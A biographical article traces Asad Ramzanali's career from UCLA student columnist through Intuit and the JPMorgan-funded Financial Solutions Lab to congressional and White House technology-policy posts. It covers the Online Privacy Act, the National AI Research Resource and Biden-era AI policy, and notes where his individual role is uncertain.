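# Asad Ramzanali's career in technology policy

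## Education and early career in Silicon Valley

Asad Ramzanali leads work on technology policy, including artificial intelligence, at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which is part of Vanderbilt University and develops policy proposals on political economy and regulation. After leaving the University of California, Los Angeles in 2011, he worked on the corporate strategy team at Intuit, which makes TurboTax and QuickBooks. He then moved to the Financial Solutions Lab, a program that funded financial technology startups serving low-income Americans, and later earned a master's degree in public policy at Harvard. From 2018 to 2022 he worked in Congress, first as a legislative fellow for Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and then for Representative Anna Eshoo, whose California district included much of Silicon Valley. He became her legislative director, the aide who runs a member's work on bills,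 votes and policy positions. From 2022 to 2025 he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he rose to chief of staff and deputy director for strategy. He joined Vanderbilt in 2025.

The order of these posts comes from his witness biography for a House hearing, *Asad Ramzanali* (2025). Vanderbilt Law School's online profile, also titled *Asad Ramzanali*, is nearly identical, so the two count as one source, which he presumably wrote or approved. Neither gives years, so dates for the period before Congress come from a student newspaper, press releases and simple calculations.

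### Congress, the White House and a university center

How much of a policy anyone can trace to Ramzanali depends largely on where he was working at the time. Congress has two main kinds of policy aides. Personal-office staff work for one senator or representative and cover all of that member's work, from floor votes to letters from constituents. Committee staff work for a committee, which holds hearings and rewrites bills in its subject area, and they tend to know that area in more depth. In Congress, Ramzanali worked for two individual members. A personal-office aide may draft an entire bill, but only the member can introduce it, and it is recorded under the member's name.

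The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is part of the president's staff. Congress created it in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. It can draft policy and coordinate the federal agencies that do research, but it cannot regulate companies. Most of what its staff write is issued under the name of the president or the office.

A university policy center has no public authority. Its staff write papers, testify at hearings and try to persuade legislators and their aides. They usually sign their work, so it is easy to see who wrote it but much harder to show any effect on a law.

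### UCLA

Ramzanali has a bachelor's degree in economics from UCLA. UCLA Burkle Center's *Asad Ramzanali*, an undated profile from his undergraduate internship at the university's center for international relations, also lists a minor in global studies. He was then in his third year, took part in Model UN and a student group called Global Business Brigades, and planned to work in international development and study it further. In *Bruin family, home are worldwide* (2011), his farewell column for the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, he recalled a spring break in the Panamanian rain forest, where he and other UCLA students worked with an indigenous community on its small tourism business. The column ran in the graduation issue on June 4, 2011, which is the best evidence for when he finished his degree.

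He was an opinion columnist from 2009 to 2011 and wrote a fair amount as a student, much of it about ordinary campus life. The titles on the Daily Bruin's *Asad Ramzanali* page for spring 2011 cover parking, student elections, writing courses and an airport shuttle. The pieces about money are more interesting, given his later work in government.

The University of California was raising fees to make up for cuts in state funding, and in September 2009 opponents staged a walkout across its campuses. Ramzanali, who paid out-of-state fees himself, sided with the administration. In *Student fee increase is necessary* (2009), he argued that the protesters were unknowingly asking for fewer language courses, lower pay for professors and less research money, since the state would not cover the gap. He thought students who wanted to protest should do it in Sacramento, the state capital. He also objected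 to the student government endorsing the walkout on behalf of students who disagreed with it.

A year later, in *Don't worry, the future looks bright* (2010), he argued that the cuts had not ruined UCLA. He checked the schedule of classes for five popular departments and found that only psychology offered fewer classes than in 2003, and only one fewer. This addressed only part of the complaint, which was also about class size. He conceded that classes had grown, but replied that increasing a lecture from 150 students to 300 would change nothing because students already got little individual attention. His evidence on access for poorer students was stronger. Admissions of low-income students had risen, and the university had expanded a program that paid all fees for families earning under $70,000.

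*UCs should use funds as they see fit* (2011), the most ambitious of these columns, argues that each campus should set its own tuition. State money had fallen to 13 percent of the university's revenue, yet the state budget still specified how much should go to summer teaching, libraries and other items. Ramzanali argued on economic grounds that the campuses "sell different products" and so should be able to charge different prices according to demand. To the objection that higher tuition would shut out low-income students, he answered that financial aid should rise with it. He also took up a proposal by Charles E. Young, a former UCLA chancellor, for the state to give the university a lump sum in exchange for contractual commitments, such as educating a set number of Californians. Ramzanali called this a step toward semi-privatization and thought it almost necessary.

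That column is weak evidence that Ramzanali, now known as an advocate of regulation, changed his mind. He was arguing about which public body should control a public university's budget, which is a different question from whether government should set rules for private companies. The 2009 piece is closer to his later career because in it he traces the problem to the legislature and argues that people should take their complaints there.

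During the same years, Ramzanali first worked inside government, as an intern in a US senator's district office. He recalled the internship in the Roosevelt Institute's interview *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), without naming the senator. District offices mostly help constituents, such as people who cannot get an answer from a federal agency, while the aides who write bills generally work in Washington. Ramzanali said he learned a lot and saw that the work was important, but missed "the bigger picture of what government could or should do". He left doubting that he could be useful in a place like that.

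### Intuit

Instead he went to work in Silicon Valley, starting on the corporate strategy team at Intuit. Such teams typically advise executives on which markets to enter and which businesses to buy or drop. This job is the least documented part of his career, and his biographies list no projects, products or decisions from his time there. The Roosevelt Institute says this period gave him a strong understanding of how large companies operate, which is plausible but can't be verified.

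The starting date of his career is also slightly uncertain. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025), his June statement to a House subcommittee, he claimed fifteen years of experience in the technology industry and technology policy. That would put the start in 2010, when he was still writing columns at UCLA. He graduated fourteen years before the hearing, and that span includes his time at Harvard. He may have rounded up or counted work he did as a student.

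### The Financial Solutions Lab

His second job is much easier to describe because the organizations behind it publicized it heavily. The Financial Solutions Lab was a joint project of JPMorgan Chase, which funded it, and the Center for Financial Services Innovation (CFSI), a nonprofit now called the Financial Health Network. JPMorgan Chase announced the lab in May 2014, in *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Commits $30 Million to Establish Financial Solutions Lab*, as a five-year initiative to find products that would help people save, improve their credit and build assets. The bank argued that the lab was needed because one in four American households relied on costly non-bank services to manage their finances.

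CFSI ran the Lab as a series of competitions, each on a single problem. The first addressed the difficulty of paying steady bills with an unsteady income. According to JPMorgan Chase (2015), nearly 300 applicants entered. Finalists pitched in New York in May 2015 to a panel that included people from JPMorgan Chase, CFSI and the financial technology industry, among them Credit Karma founder Ken Lin, and nine applicants won.

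Each winner received $250,000 in capital, along with mentoring, introductions to possible national partners, and professional services from firms such as the design group IDEO.org and the law firm Paul Hastings. Writing as a vice chairman of J.P. Morgan, Wintroub said in *Seeding Innovative Solutions to Help Weather Financial Shocks* that the bank's own experts also served as mentors. Intuit had a representative on the Lab's advisory council. This is one link between Ramzanali's two employers, though no source connects it to his move.

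Digit and Propel illustrate the range of the first nine companies. Digit, in San Francisco, sold a consumer finance product that analyzed a customer's spending and automatically moved spare money from a checking account into savings. Propel, in Brooklyn, simplified applications for food stamps, a government program that many people found hard to use. It shortened the first form, made it work on a phone and removed the need to submit paper documents.

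A second competition, in 2016, focused on sudden expenses such as a medical bill or a lost job. *Financial Solutions Lab Announces Winners of $3 Million Fintech Competition* (Financial Solutions Lab, 2016) reported more than 300 applicants and again nine winners. Each winner received $250,000 "in a form suited to their needs". This flexibility mattered because the winners included both startups and EARN, a national nonprofit with a savings program for working families.

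It is unclear how much the Lab helped its companies. By June 2016 the first nine had raised nearly $90 million in funding and acquisition deals, but that total mixes investment with the sale of companies, and some of the money would surely have come without the Lab. JPMorganChase's *What Works* (2024) offers a better comparison. It found that participating companies had raised more capital and attracted significantly more customers than unsuccessful applicants. But the judges had been trying to pick the strongest applicants, so a gap of this kind would probably have appeared even if the Lab had not helped the winners. JPMorganChase was also assessing a program that it had paid for.

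Ramzanali's own role is less clear. He told the House subcommittee that he had gone from Intuit to "managing the Financial Solutions Lab". Financial Health Network's *Asad Ramzanali*, a profile by his former employer, says only that he "helped stand up" the Lab, and Tech Policy Press' *Asad Ramzanali*, a contributor page, combines the two descriptions. PYMNTS's *Entrepreneurialism Will Pave Path To Financial Inclusion, Says CFSI Director*, an interview looking back on 2015, identifies Ryan Falvey as director, so Ramzanali did not head the Lab, at least that year. Neither announcement of winners names Ramzanali. He was most likely an early staff member who ran much of the program from day to day. Whether he had a say in choosing Digit, Propel or any of the other winners is unknown.

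His dates at the Lab are also inferred. Harvard's master's in public policy normally takes two years, and he was working in Congress by 2018. If he went straight from the Lab to Harvard and from Harvard to Congress, he left the Lab around the summer of 2016. He would then have been there for all of the first class and the selection of the second. The phrase "helped stand up" also suggests that he started soon after the Lab's 2014 launch.

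In April 2026 the Financial Health Network, Ramzanali's former employer, interviewed him before a panel he was to moderate at EMERGE, the annual conference where the Lab had presented its first winners eleven years earlier. In the interview, *Asad Ramzanali* (2026), he said that AI could make financial products cheaper and extend them to more people, but could also entrench old harms such as discrimination. He thought both were already happening.

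### The turn to public policy

In the Roosevelt Institute interview, Ramzanali explained why he left business. He had been considering business school when, in the middle of complaining about government and politics, he asked himself why he was not also applying to policy schools. "I could complain, or I could be part of the solution," he said. He did not think working for a company was bad, but he wanted to work at a scale that affected the public as a whole, and he had been watching the state fail to regulate the problems the technology industry was creating. By then he believed that government ought to work, and that this mattered most when it was failing.

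He told this story in August 2026, about ten years after the decision, for a series in which the institute introduces "champions" of progressive policy. He may have simplified his reasons in hindsight. The UCLA profile suggests a less abrupt turn, since as a third-year student he already planned further study in a field concerned with public welfare. His job at the Lab, where a bank funded products for poorer households, was not a conventional business job either. He seems to have wanted that sort of work before the internship, and to have changed his opinion afterwards of government as a place to do it.

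He applied to both kinds of school and earned his Master of Public Policy at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. His official biographies omit the years, but 2016 to 2018 is most likely. Some of his student writing from UCLA is easy to find, but none from Harvard is, so it is hard to tell what he thought in those years about technology companies or how to regulate them. His business background carried over into his first job in Congress. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that he specialized in banking and technology policy during his fellowship with Schatz.

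## Work for Senator Schatz and Representative Eshoo, 2018 to 2022

Ramzanali worked in Congress for about four years, mostly for Anna Eshoo. He started in 2018 as a legislative fellow, a temporary aide, in Brian Schatz's Senate office. MeriTalk's *Asad Ramzanali Joins Eshoo's Office as Tech Policy Adviser* (2019) reported on January 4 that he was joining her office as senior technology policy adviser. He later became Eshoo's legislative director, and the Conference Board's profile, *Asad Ramzanali*, says he joined OSTP in May 2022. His biographies do not date the promotion, so it is unclear which title he held when her office worked on a particular bill.

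Four years before May 2022 was the spring of 2018, about when Ramzanali would have finished at Harvard, so he probably worked for Schatz for well under a year. His witness biography, *Asad Ramzanali*, calls it a "short stint". Schatz was the senior Democrat on the Senate's communications subcommittee, according to Eggerton in *Rep. Eshoo Names New Tech Advisor*, but no source connects Ramzanali with a particular banking or technology bill from those months.

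Eggerton adds a job that the official biographies leave out. He describes Ramzanali as a former research assistant at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and as a research assistant to Tom Wheeler, its former chairman. The second is more likely to be right, because Wheeler left the FCC in January 2017 and took a fellowship at Harvard's Kennedy School, where Ramzanali was probably a student by then.

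Eshoo sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer privacy and telecommunications. Stanford Rewired's *Technology and Government* lists her as chair of its health subcommittee and a senior member of its communications and technology subcommittee. Ramzanali worked on the committee's business as a member of Eshoo's staff, not the committee's. OSTP later described him as having worked for Eshoo, and he told the communications subcommittee in 2025 that he had been a staffer "for a member of this Subcommittee". None of his biographies lists a committee post.

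An aide in that position can brief the member before hearings, write questions and amendments, and recommend how to vote. The chairs and their staff decide which bills get a hearing or a vote. Eshoo was a chair, but of the health subcommittee, so she could not schedule a vote on her own technology bills.

### The Online Privacy Act

The United States has separate federal privacy laws for fields such as health and credit, but no general one. Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, another Democrat from Silicon Valley, set out to write one. Ramzanali had been Eshoo's technology adviser for about six months when the two representatives sent a draft to interested groups in June 2019 and asked for comments by July 12, according to Akin Gump's *Senior California Democrats Stake Out Privacy Position with Draft Federal Framework* (2019). They introduced the bill on November 5.

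The draft changed a good deal before it became a bill, because of either the comments or second thoughts in the two offices. *New Privacy and Personal Data Acts Introduced in the House and Senate* (Pagano, Kohne and colleagues, 2019) compared the two versions. The draft let people opt out of data collection for personalized content, while the bill required companies to ask before collecting data to personalize a service around someone's behavior. The bill also narrowed the small-business exemption from companies with fewer than 500,000 users to those with fewer than 250,000. Other changes favored companies. For example, the deadline for warning customers of a breach likely to cause further harm went from 72 hours to 14 days.

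The bill starts by giving users the right to see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and to choose how long the company can keep it. They could ask for a human to review an important decision made by software, and a company would need their consent before using their data for machine learning. They could also move their data to another service, but Pagano and colleagues note that this right would apply only to companies with more than 10 million users and little competition. The right matters most where a company has few rivals, and the limit would spare smaller companies the expense of building transfer tools.

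The bill would also put duties on companies whether or not a user exercises a right. Eshoo and Lofgren write in *Summary of the Online Privacy Act*, which describes the 2021 version, that a company would have to explain why it needed the data it collected, collect as little as possible, and limit which employees could see it. The company could not sell or disclose personal information without explicit consent, use the contents of private emails to target ads, or process data in ways that violated civil rights. The bill would also ban "dark patterns", designs that trick people into agreeing to something.

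A new Digital Privacy Agency would write the detailed rules and fine violators. The sponsors modeled it on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent regulator that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. They proposed a staff of about 1,600 and raised the agency's authorized budget from $200 million in the draft to $550 million. The maximum fine matched the Federal Trade Commission's, which was $42,530 per incident according to AdExchanger's *Democrats Propose Federal Privacy Legislation That’s Tougher Than CCPA* (2019). State attorneys general and individuals could also sue. An individual could hand a damages claim to a nonprofit, which could bring a collective case for many users.

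The most contentious question was whether a federal law should override state privacy laws. Technology companies wanted a single national standard to replace California's strong law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and others like it. Eshoo and Lofgren's bill left state laws in place. The 2026 version specifies that a state law gives way only where it conflicts with the federal one, and that a stricter state law does not count as conflicting. Biometric Update's *House bill sets up new clash over federal privacy rules* (2026) calls this a floor, not a ceiling. The choice protected Californians but denied the industry the main thing it wanted from a federal law.

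Eshoo kept to this position after Ramzanali left. In 2022 a rival bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would have created national privacy rights but overridden many state laws. IAPP's *US reps. reintroduce Online Privacy Act* lists Eshoo and Lofgren among the Californians who opposed it for that reason. That June, in *Eshoo Opening Statement at Legislative Hearing on Bipartisan, Bicameral Privacy Legislation*, she insisted that federal law must not undermine California's. The rival bill did not become law either.

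Privacy groups liked the Online Privacy Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC) *Bill to Establish Data Protection Agency Introduced in Congress* (2019) ranked it first among the privacy bills then before Congress. EPIC had commented on the draft, so it was partly praising a bill it had helped to shape. Free Press Action's *The Eshoo-Lofgren Online Privacy Act Recognizes That Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights* (2019) welcomed the protections against using personal data to deny people jobs, housing or credit. The group had published model legislation on the same subject earlier that year.

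Public Knowledge, another group consulted on the draft, was more critical. Public Knowledge (2019) praised the federal floor and the right to sue but thought the small-business exemption too broad, since a small company that mishandles data can do serious harm. It also objected that the bill relied heavily on notice and choice, in which a company describes what it does and the user clicks to agree. It repeated this objection to the 2021 version, saying that asking for consent leaves each consumer to work out which uses of data are harmful. It still thought the bill would substantially improve on existing law.

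This criticism is fair, because although the bill limited what companies could collect, which protects people who never read a privacy notice, many of its other protections depended on consent. Ramzanali's own views now seem closer to Public Knowledge's. In his 2026 interview with the Roosevelt Institute, he said that if people are upset about constant surveillance, Congress should ban surveillance business models. He dismissed laws that leave people to opt out company by company, in settings that are hard to find. The Online Privacy Act did not ban those business models, but it was stronger than an opt-out law because it mostly required companies to ask first.

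The Online Privacy Act never came close to passing. The 2019 version had five sponsors, all Democrats, and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Online Privacy Act of 2019* (2019). Eshoo and Lofgren reintroduced it on November 18, 2021, with eight sponsors, also all Democrats. IAPP's *Lawmakers reintroduce Online Privacy Act* (2021) notes two additions: a civil rights office inside the new agency and a role for state privacy regulators in enforcement. In February 2022, Lofgren held a hearing on privacy in the Committee on House Administration, which she chaired. That committee had no authority over the bill, which the House had referred elsewhere.

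They introduced it a third time in 2023, after Ramzanali had left for the White House. On March 19, 2026, Lofgren introduced a fourth version, H.R. 8014, on her own because Eshoo had retired from Congress. MeriTalk reported at the time that none of the three earlier versions had received a vote or a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill. National Law Review's *Data Privacy Update* (2026) said the new one was unlikely to get much attention with a single sponsor and no Republican support. The bill expires on January 3, 2027, when the next Congress begins.

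A month after Lofgren's bill, House Republicans introduced their own privacy bill, the Secure Data Act. Like Lofgren's bill, it would let people see, correct, delete and move their data, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). But it would allow targeted advertising and the sale of people's data unless they opt out, whereas Lofgren's bill would require companies to get explicit consent before selling it.

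Ramzanali almost certainly worked on the Online Privacy Act, since he was Eshoo's technology specialist from its first draft to its second introduction. No source says that he drafted any of it, however. It is impossible to tell how much of the text he wrote, because Lofgren's staff were also writing it and outside groups were sending in suggestions, so it is safest to attribute the bill to the two offices.

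### Banning surveillance advertising

Eshoo's office took a more direct approach in its next big bill on personal data, the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, which she introduced with Representative Jan Schakowsky and Senator Cory Booker on January 18, 2022. It would stop advertising networks and platforms from using personal data to target ads, even with the user's consent. *Schakowsky, Eshoo, Booker Introduce Bill to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2022), from Schakowsky's office, sets out the exceptions. A company could still match ads to the content of a page, such as a running-shoe ad beside an article about marathons. It could also target a broad area such as a city or state, but not a zip code. The bill would also bar advertisers themselves from targeting people by race, gender or religion, or using data bought from brokers.

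*Reactions to the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act* (Hendrix, 2022) collected responses to the bill. EPIC, the Anti-Defamation League and Common Sense Media supported it, as did privacy-focused companies such as DuckDuckGo. The advertising industry strongly opposed it. Randall Rothenberg of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, whose members include Google and Facebook, predicted that it would destroy the Postal Service and kill American retailing. The Network Advertising Initiative, which represents online advertising companies, argued that it would hurt small businesses and help the largest platforms.

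Eric Seufert, who writes about mobile advertising, asked the better question of why the law should stop people who want targeted ads from agreeing to them. The sponsors answered that the harm extends beyond the person who agrees. Eshoo blamed the business model for disinformation, discrimination and voter suppression, all of which affect people who never agreed to the ads. That is a reasonable argument for a ban if targeted advertising causes those harms to the extent she claimed.

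The bill came up at a House hearing in early March 2022 and went no further. Eshoo reintroduced it in September 2023, and LegiList's *Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2023* (2023) shows that it stopped at a subcommittee. Ramzanali still worked for Eshoo when she first introduced the bill, but no source connects him to it. The bill is close to what he now recommends. He may have helped shape it, but he could equally have learned the idea in her office, from Eshoo or from the advocates who had been campaigning for a ban since early 2021.

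### The National AI Research Resource

One of Eshoo's technology bills from these years became law. Training large AI models takes more computing power than universities can usually afford, which leaves much of the research to a few rich companies. The Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) at Stanford University, which is in Eshoo's district, wrote to Congress and President Trump asking for a "national research cloud" and a task force to plan it, ExecutiveGov reported.

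In June 2020 Eshoo introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act, with support from both parties and a matching bill in the Senate. The act would set up a group of experts from government, universities and industry to work out how a shared national pool of computing power and data could operate, who would run it and what it would cost. Congress added the proposal to that year's defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021. Lawmakers often attach small measures like this one to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year, but the Online Privacy Act was much too large and disputed for that.

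The task force, led jointly by OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF), began work in 2021. Stanford HAI had called for the task force, and its *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) supported most of the early proposals. The final plan came out in January 2023. The 2020 law had funded only planning, and Congress did not go on to fund the full resource.

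President Biden started a smaller version by executive order instead. The NSF and other agencies launched it as a pilot on January 24, 2024, and NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) called it a first step toward shared research infrastructure. Eshoo also supported a second bill, the CREATE AI Act, to make the resource permanent. She promoted it in a speech at an HAI event in fall 2023, described in Stanford University's *Legislation bolsters public AI research efforts* (2023), but it had not passed when she left Congress in January 2025. In June 2025, Ramzanali told the House subcommittee that the resource was still "a small-scale pilot" at the NSF. He recommended it as a solution to the cost of AI research, which even the largest American universities could not cover alone.

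A year later, in the Roosevelt Institute interview, he recalled working with members of Congress on several technology bills that were "well written and recognized as such" but did not become law. He said he found it frustrating to see good ideas go unused. He did not name the bills. The Online Privacy Act fits his description well, given EPIC's ranking, and the surveillance advertising bill also fits, but the task force act does not because it passed.

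Ramzanali may have left out the task force act because he had little to do with it, even though he was Eshoo's technology adviser when she introduced it. Or he may have been thinking of a different kind of bill. He said the failed bills "could have protected people from real harm", which fits rules for companies much better than a plan to give researchers more computers.

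## At the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2022 to 2025

Ramzanali joined OSTP in May 2022 as director of legislative affairs, handling the office's dealings with Congress. On November 15, OSTP announced that he would succeed Marc Aidinoff as chief of staff. He later also became deputy director for strategy and a special assistant to the president. He seems to have stayed until the Biden administration ended in January 2025.

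### The office he joined

OSTP had no permanent director when Ramzanali arrived. Eric Lander, a geneticist and Biden's first choice for the job, had resigned in February 2022 after a White House investigation found evidence that he had bullied staff. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and one of his deputies, then ran the office. FAS's *Big Issues for Science Policy in a Challenging World*, an account of a later talk by Nelson, describes her as acting director. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had led the federal standards agency in the 1990s, took over in early October. Ramzanali worked under Nelson for five months and under Prabhakar for more than two years, becoming chief of staff about six weeks after Prabhakar took over.

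The office had many more staff than its own budget paid for. Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a study for Congress's nonpartisan research service, found that the budget supported the equivalent of 26 full-time employees in the 2022 fiscal year. A staff list from that October had 136 names. Most of the others were on loan from federal agencies, universities and nonprofits, or were fellows whose salaries often came from scientific societies and foundations.

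This arrangement brought in specialists whom OSTP could not otherwise afford, but it raised questions about who was paying them. In March 2022, two months before Ramzanali arrived, Politico reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had given money to a nonprofit that supported officials' salaries. It supported at least two people at OSTP, including, for six weeks, the chief of staff. Schmidt's philanthropic organization denied undue influence and pointed out that the law allowed such appointments.

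Dean Ball, who worked at OSTP under President Trump in 2025, said in Statecraft's interview *How the Trump White House Really* that the office "has no formal power" and controls no budget. Blevins and Roan describe a more useful role, in which OSTP carries the president's priorities to the agencies, gets them to coordinate their research and helps settle disputes between them. Both accounts can be right, because OSTP staff can have a good deal of influence but need the president, the budget office or an agency to act on their advice.

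The law also allows the president to appoint up to four associate directors, one of whom can serve as the government's chief technology officer. All four need Senate confirmation. Biden had not nominated anyone for these posts by July 2023, and they were still vacant a year later. In February 2022, while Ramzanali was still on her staff, Eshoo had signed a letter urging Biden to choose a chief technology officer.

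Instead, OSTP's director appointed deputy directors, who do not need Senate confirmation, to lead most of its policy teams. This avoided a slow and uncertain process, but Blevins and Roan note that Senate-confirmed officials sometimes carry more weight in negotiations with other agencies. When Ramzanali became a deputy director, he therefore had a senior title inside OSTP without that additional authority.

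### His three posts

A director of legislative affairs follows bills, answers questions from members of Congress and prepares colleagues to testify. The job was a natural move for Ramzanali, who had spent four years on the congressional side of that work. The team was small. *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (White House, 2023) lists his successor, Alexandrine De Bianchi, with one deputy and two fellows. Ramzanali held the post while the Senate was considering Prabhakar's nomination, a process in which legislative staff normally help the nominee.

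As chief of staff, Ramzanali had a much broader job. When Aidinoff took the post in January 2022, the White House said he would coordinate the work of the director and the office's divisions, from climate and energy to health and technology. It mentioned pandemic preparedness, cancer and "algorithmic accountability", meaning efforts to make organizations answer for decisions they make with software. A deputy helped with daily management. Ramzanali presumably inherited similar duties, although Prabhakar could have divided the work differently.

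Ramzanali was chief of staff before he also became deputy director for strategy. The October 2023 staff list gives only the first title. The next evidence, which gives both, is the 2024 Plum Book, a list of senior federal jobs, including those open to political appointees, that Congress publishes every four years through the Government Publishing Office. That edition, *United States Government Policy and Supporting Positions* (2024), uses data from July 16, 2024. Its chapter on the president's staff, *Executive Office of the President* (2024), also lists him as a special assistant to the president, the third of the main White House staff ranks, below assistant and deputy assistant.

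He therefore gained the title between October 2023 and July 2024. The change may have been part of a wider reshuffle, because his colleague Kei Koizumi also went from plain deputy director to a longer title of the same rank. The Plum Book lists Ramzanali's combined post separately from an ordinary chief of staff position, which was vacant.

His duties as deputy director for strategy are less clear. OSTP's six policy teams covered climate, energy, health, national security, science and society, and technology. Strategy was not among them, so the title suggests planning across the whole office. The World Science Forum, an international conference, describes him in its biography *Mr Asad Ramzanali* as an adviser to Prabhakar, whose priorities included AI, semiconductor research, cancer and climate science. By then she oversaw about 150 people.

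The program for that conference, held in Budapest, is also the last dated record of him in the job. It lists him for two sessions on November 21, 2024, one on trust and evidence in policymaking and the other on government support for science (World Science Forum, 2024). Prabhakar was still director on January 14, 2025, when she spoke at George Washington University, according to GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025). Ramzanali was a political appointee, and such appointees normally leave with the president who appointed them, so he most likely left on January 20 or shortly before.

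### The CHIPS and Science Act

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022, three months after Ramzanali arrived. The law provided $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories in the United States, $11 billion for chip research and development, and a tax credit for new plants. It also authorized much larger budgets for the National Science Foundation and other research agencies, but these were only targets, because Congress has to provide the money separately each year.

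Much of that money never arrived. In June 2024 Prabhakar complained in an interview of a "very significant cut" to federal research in the latest budget, which she blamed on spending caps demanded by Republicans (Hendrix, 2024, *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*).

The Commerce Department ran the subsidies and most of the chip research programs. OSTP helped agencies coordinate their research, which led to a national strategy for microelectronics research in March 2024. Dana Weinstein was OSTP's special adviser on the law's research programs.

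Ramzanali was OSTP's main contact with Congress when both chambers passed the act in late July 2022. He may have answered questions about the science provisions or helped gather support for them, but no source describes his role. The announcement of his promotion attributed the initial work on implementing the law to Aidinoff's time as chief of staff.

His World Science Forum biography goes further about his years in Congress, crediting him with having "authored several pieces of legislation that were signed into law" on AI, research, privacy, broadband and semiconductors. It names none of them. The AI law was probably Eshoo's task force act, in which case he had more to do with it than his later comments about failed bills suggest. The defense bill that included that act also authorized the chip subsidies that Congress funded in 2022, so he could have worked on an early part of the semiconductor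 program too. The privacy law is harder to identify, since the Online Privacy Act never passed. "Authored" presumably means he drafted text for Eshoo, and the claim comes from his own side.

The CHIPS and Science Act outlasted the Biden administration, but not in the form Biden had intended. President Trump called it "horrible" in March 2025 and asked Congress to get rid of it. Congress instead raised the tax credit for chip plants from 25 to 35 percent that July. In August the government took a stake of roughly 10 percent in Intel, funded partly with grants it had not yet paid the company. The Commerce Department also moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit running the law's main research center. The factory program thus did better than the research program, the part of the law closest to OSTP's work.

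### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4, 2022, after a year of consultation. It sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or their access to important services. These systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, and protect people's data. People should know when a system is being used and how it affects them, and they should be able to turn to a human instead where appropriate. A technical companion explains how a company or agency could put each principle into practice, for example by testing a hiring tool for bias before using it.

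The Blueprint was much more OSTP's own work than the other policies described here, and it also shows the limits of the office because it was not binding. A bank that ignored it would have broken no rule unless its conduct also violated an existing law, such as the ban on discrimination in lending. Supporters hoped that agencies and legislators would turn the principles into requirements.

The White House budget office's 2024 instructions on federal agencies' use of AI required testing and other safeguards for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025 but kept requirements for testing, human oversight and appeals in high-impact uses. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had no legal force, so the administration could stop using it without repealing it, and did.

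Ramzanali had little time to shape the document. Nelson's science and society team had been developing it since 2021, and OSTP released it six weeks before announcing his promotion. In the announcement, OSTP credited the launch to Aidinoff's tenure. Ramzanali may have explained the document to congressional offices as legislative director, and he would have dealt with what followed its release once he became chief of staff. He knew its subject from the Online Privacy Act, which included a similar right to human review.

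### The 2023 executive order on AI

ChatGPT came out two weeks after OSTP announced Ramzanali's promotion, and AI soon became a much higher priority for the White House. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that assigned tasks to agencies across the government. It required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the Commerce Department. It also addressed discrimination, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Prabhakar told Hendrix the aim was to manage the risks "so that we can seize the benefits".

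Unlike an OSTP paper, an executive order can direct agencies. This order made Prabhakar vice chair of a council on the government's use of AI and required OSTP to help plan the hiring of more AI specialists. It also started the National AI Research Resource pilot.

OSTP's most concrete assignment concerned synthetic DNA. Researchers can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and officials worried that AI would make it easier for someone to design a dangerous pathogen and then order the DNA needed to make it. In April 2024 OSTP issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. OSTP relied on conditions attached to research funding because it could not regulate the suppliers directly.

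Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led much of the administration's work on AI. Four weeks before Biden signed the order, OSTP's own specialists included Ben Buchanan on cybersecurity and AI, Wade Shen at the National AI Initiative Office and Deirdre Mulligan as principal deputy chief technology officer. Ramzanali's job was to coordinate their divisions, so he very likely helped manage OSTP's contribution to the order, though no source credits him with writing any particular provision.

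Carrying out the order took many more people. After June 2024, NITRD, a federal program that coordinates computing research, thanked its AI working group in its newsletter for helping. The program's director was on OSTP's staff list.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On Law, disrupted's podcast *Inside White House AI Policy*, a member of the new administration recalled the early repeals and said the guiding idea was to win an AI race with China. The revocation ended the order's instructions but did not automatically undo everything agencies had done under them. For example, the AI Safety Institute, which Prabhakar said Biden had told the standards agency to create, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2025 Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the DNA screening framework.

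### AI Aspirations

By mid-2024 Prabhakar wanted to talk more about what the government could do with AI. On June 13 OSTP held a conference in Washington, AI Aspirations, about uses of the technology that companies were unlikely to develop on their own. Officials presented seven goals, which the White House listed in *At AI Aspirations, Leaders Project a Vision* (2024). One was to develop drugs in months instead of decades, and another was to forecast the weather for individual neighborhoods. The others concerned education, the electrical grid, materials for making chips, transportation and government services.

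Prabhakar told Hendrix that many of these projects needed something other than a better chatbot. A forecasting model, for instance, has to learn from weather sensor data, and a medical model from biological and clinical data. Public agencies collect or fund much of that data, which is a good reason for them to be involved.

Hendrix raised a complaint from a nurses' union representative, who had said that talk of AI curing cancer did not match what nurses saw in hospitals, where software was taking over their decisions. Prabhakar replied that some employers were using AI to watch workers in ways that dehumanized their jobs, and that unions should help decide how workplaces use it.

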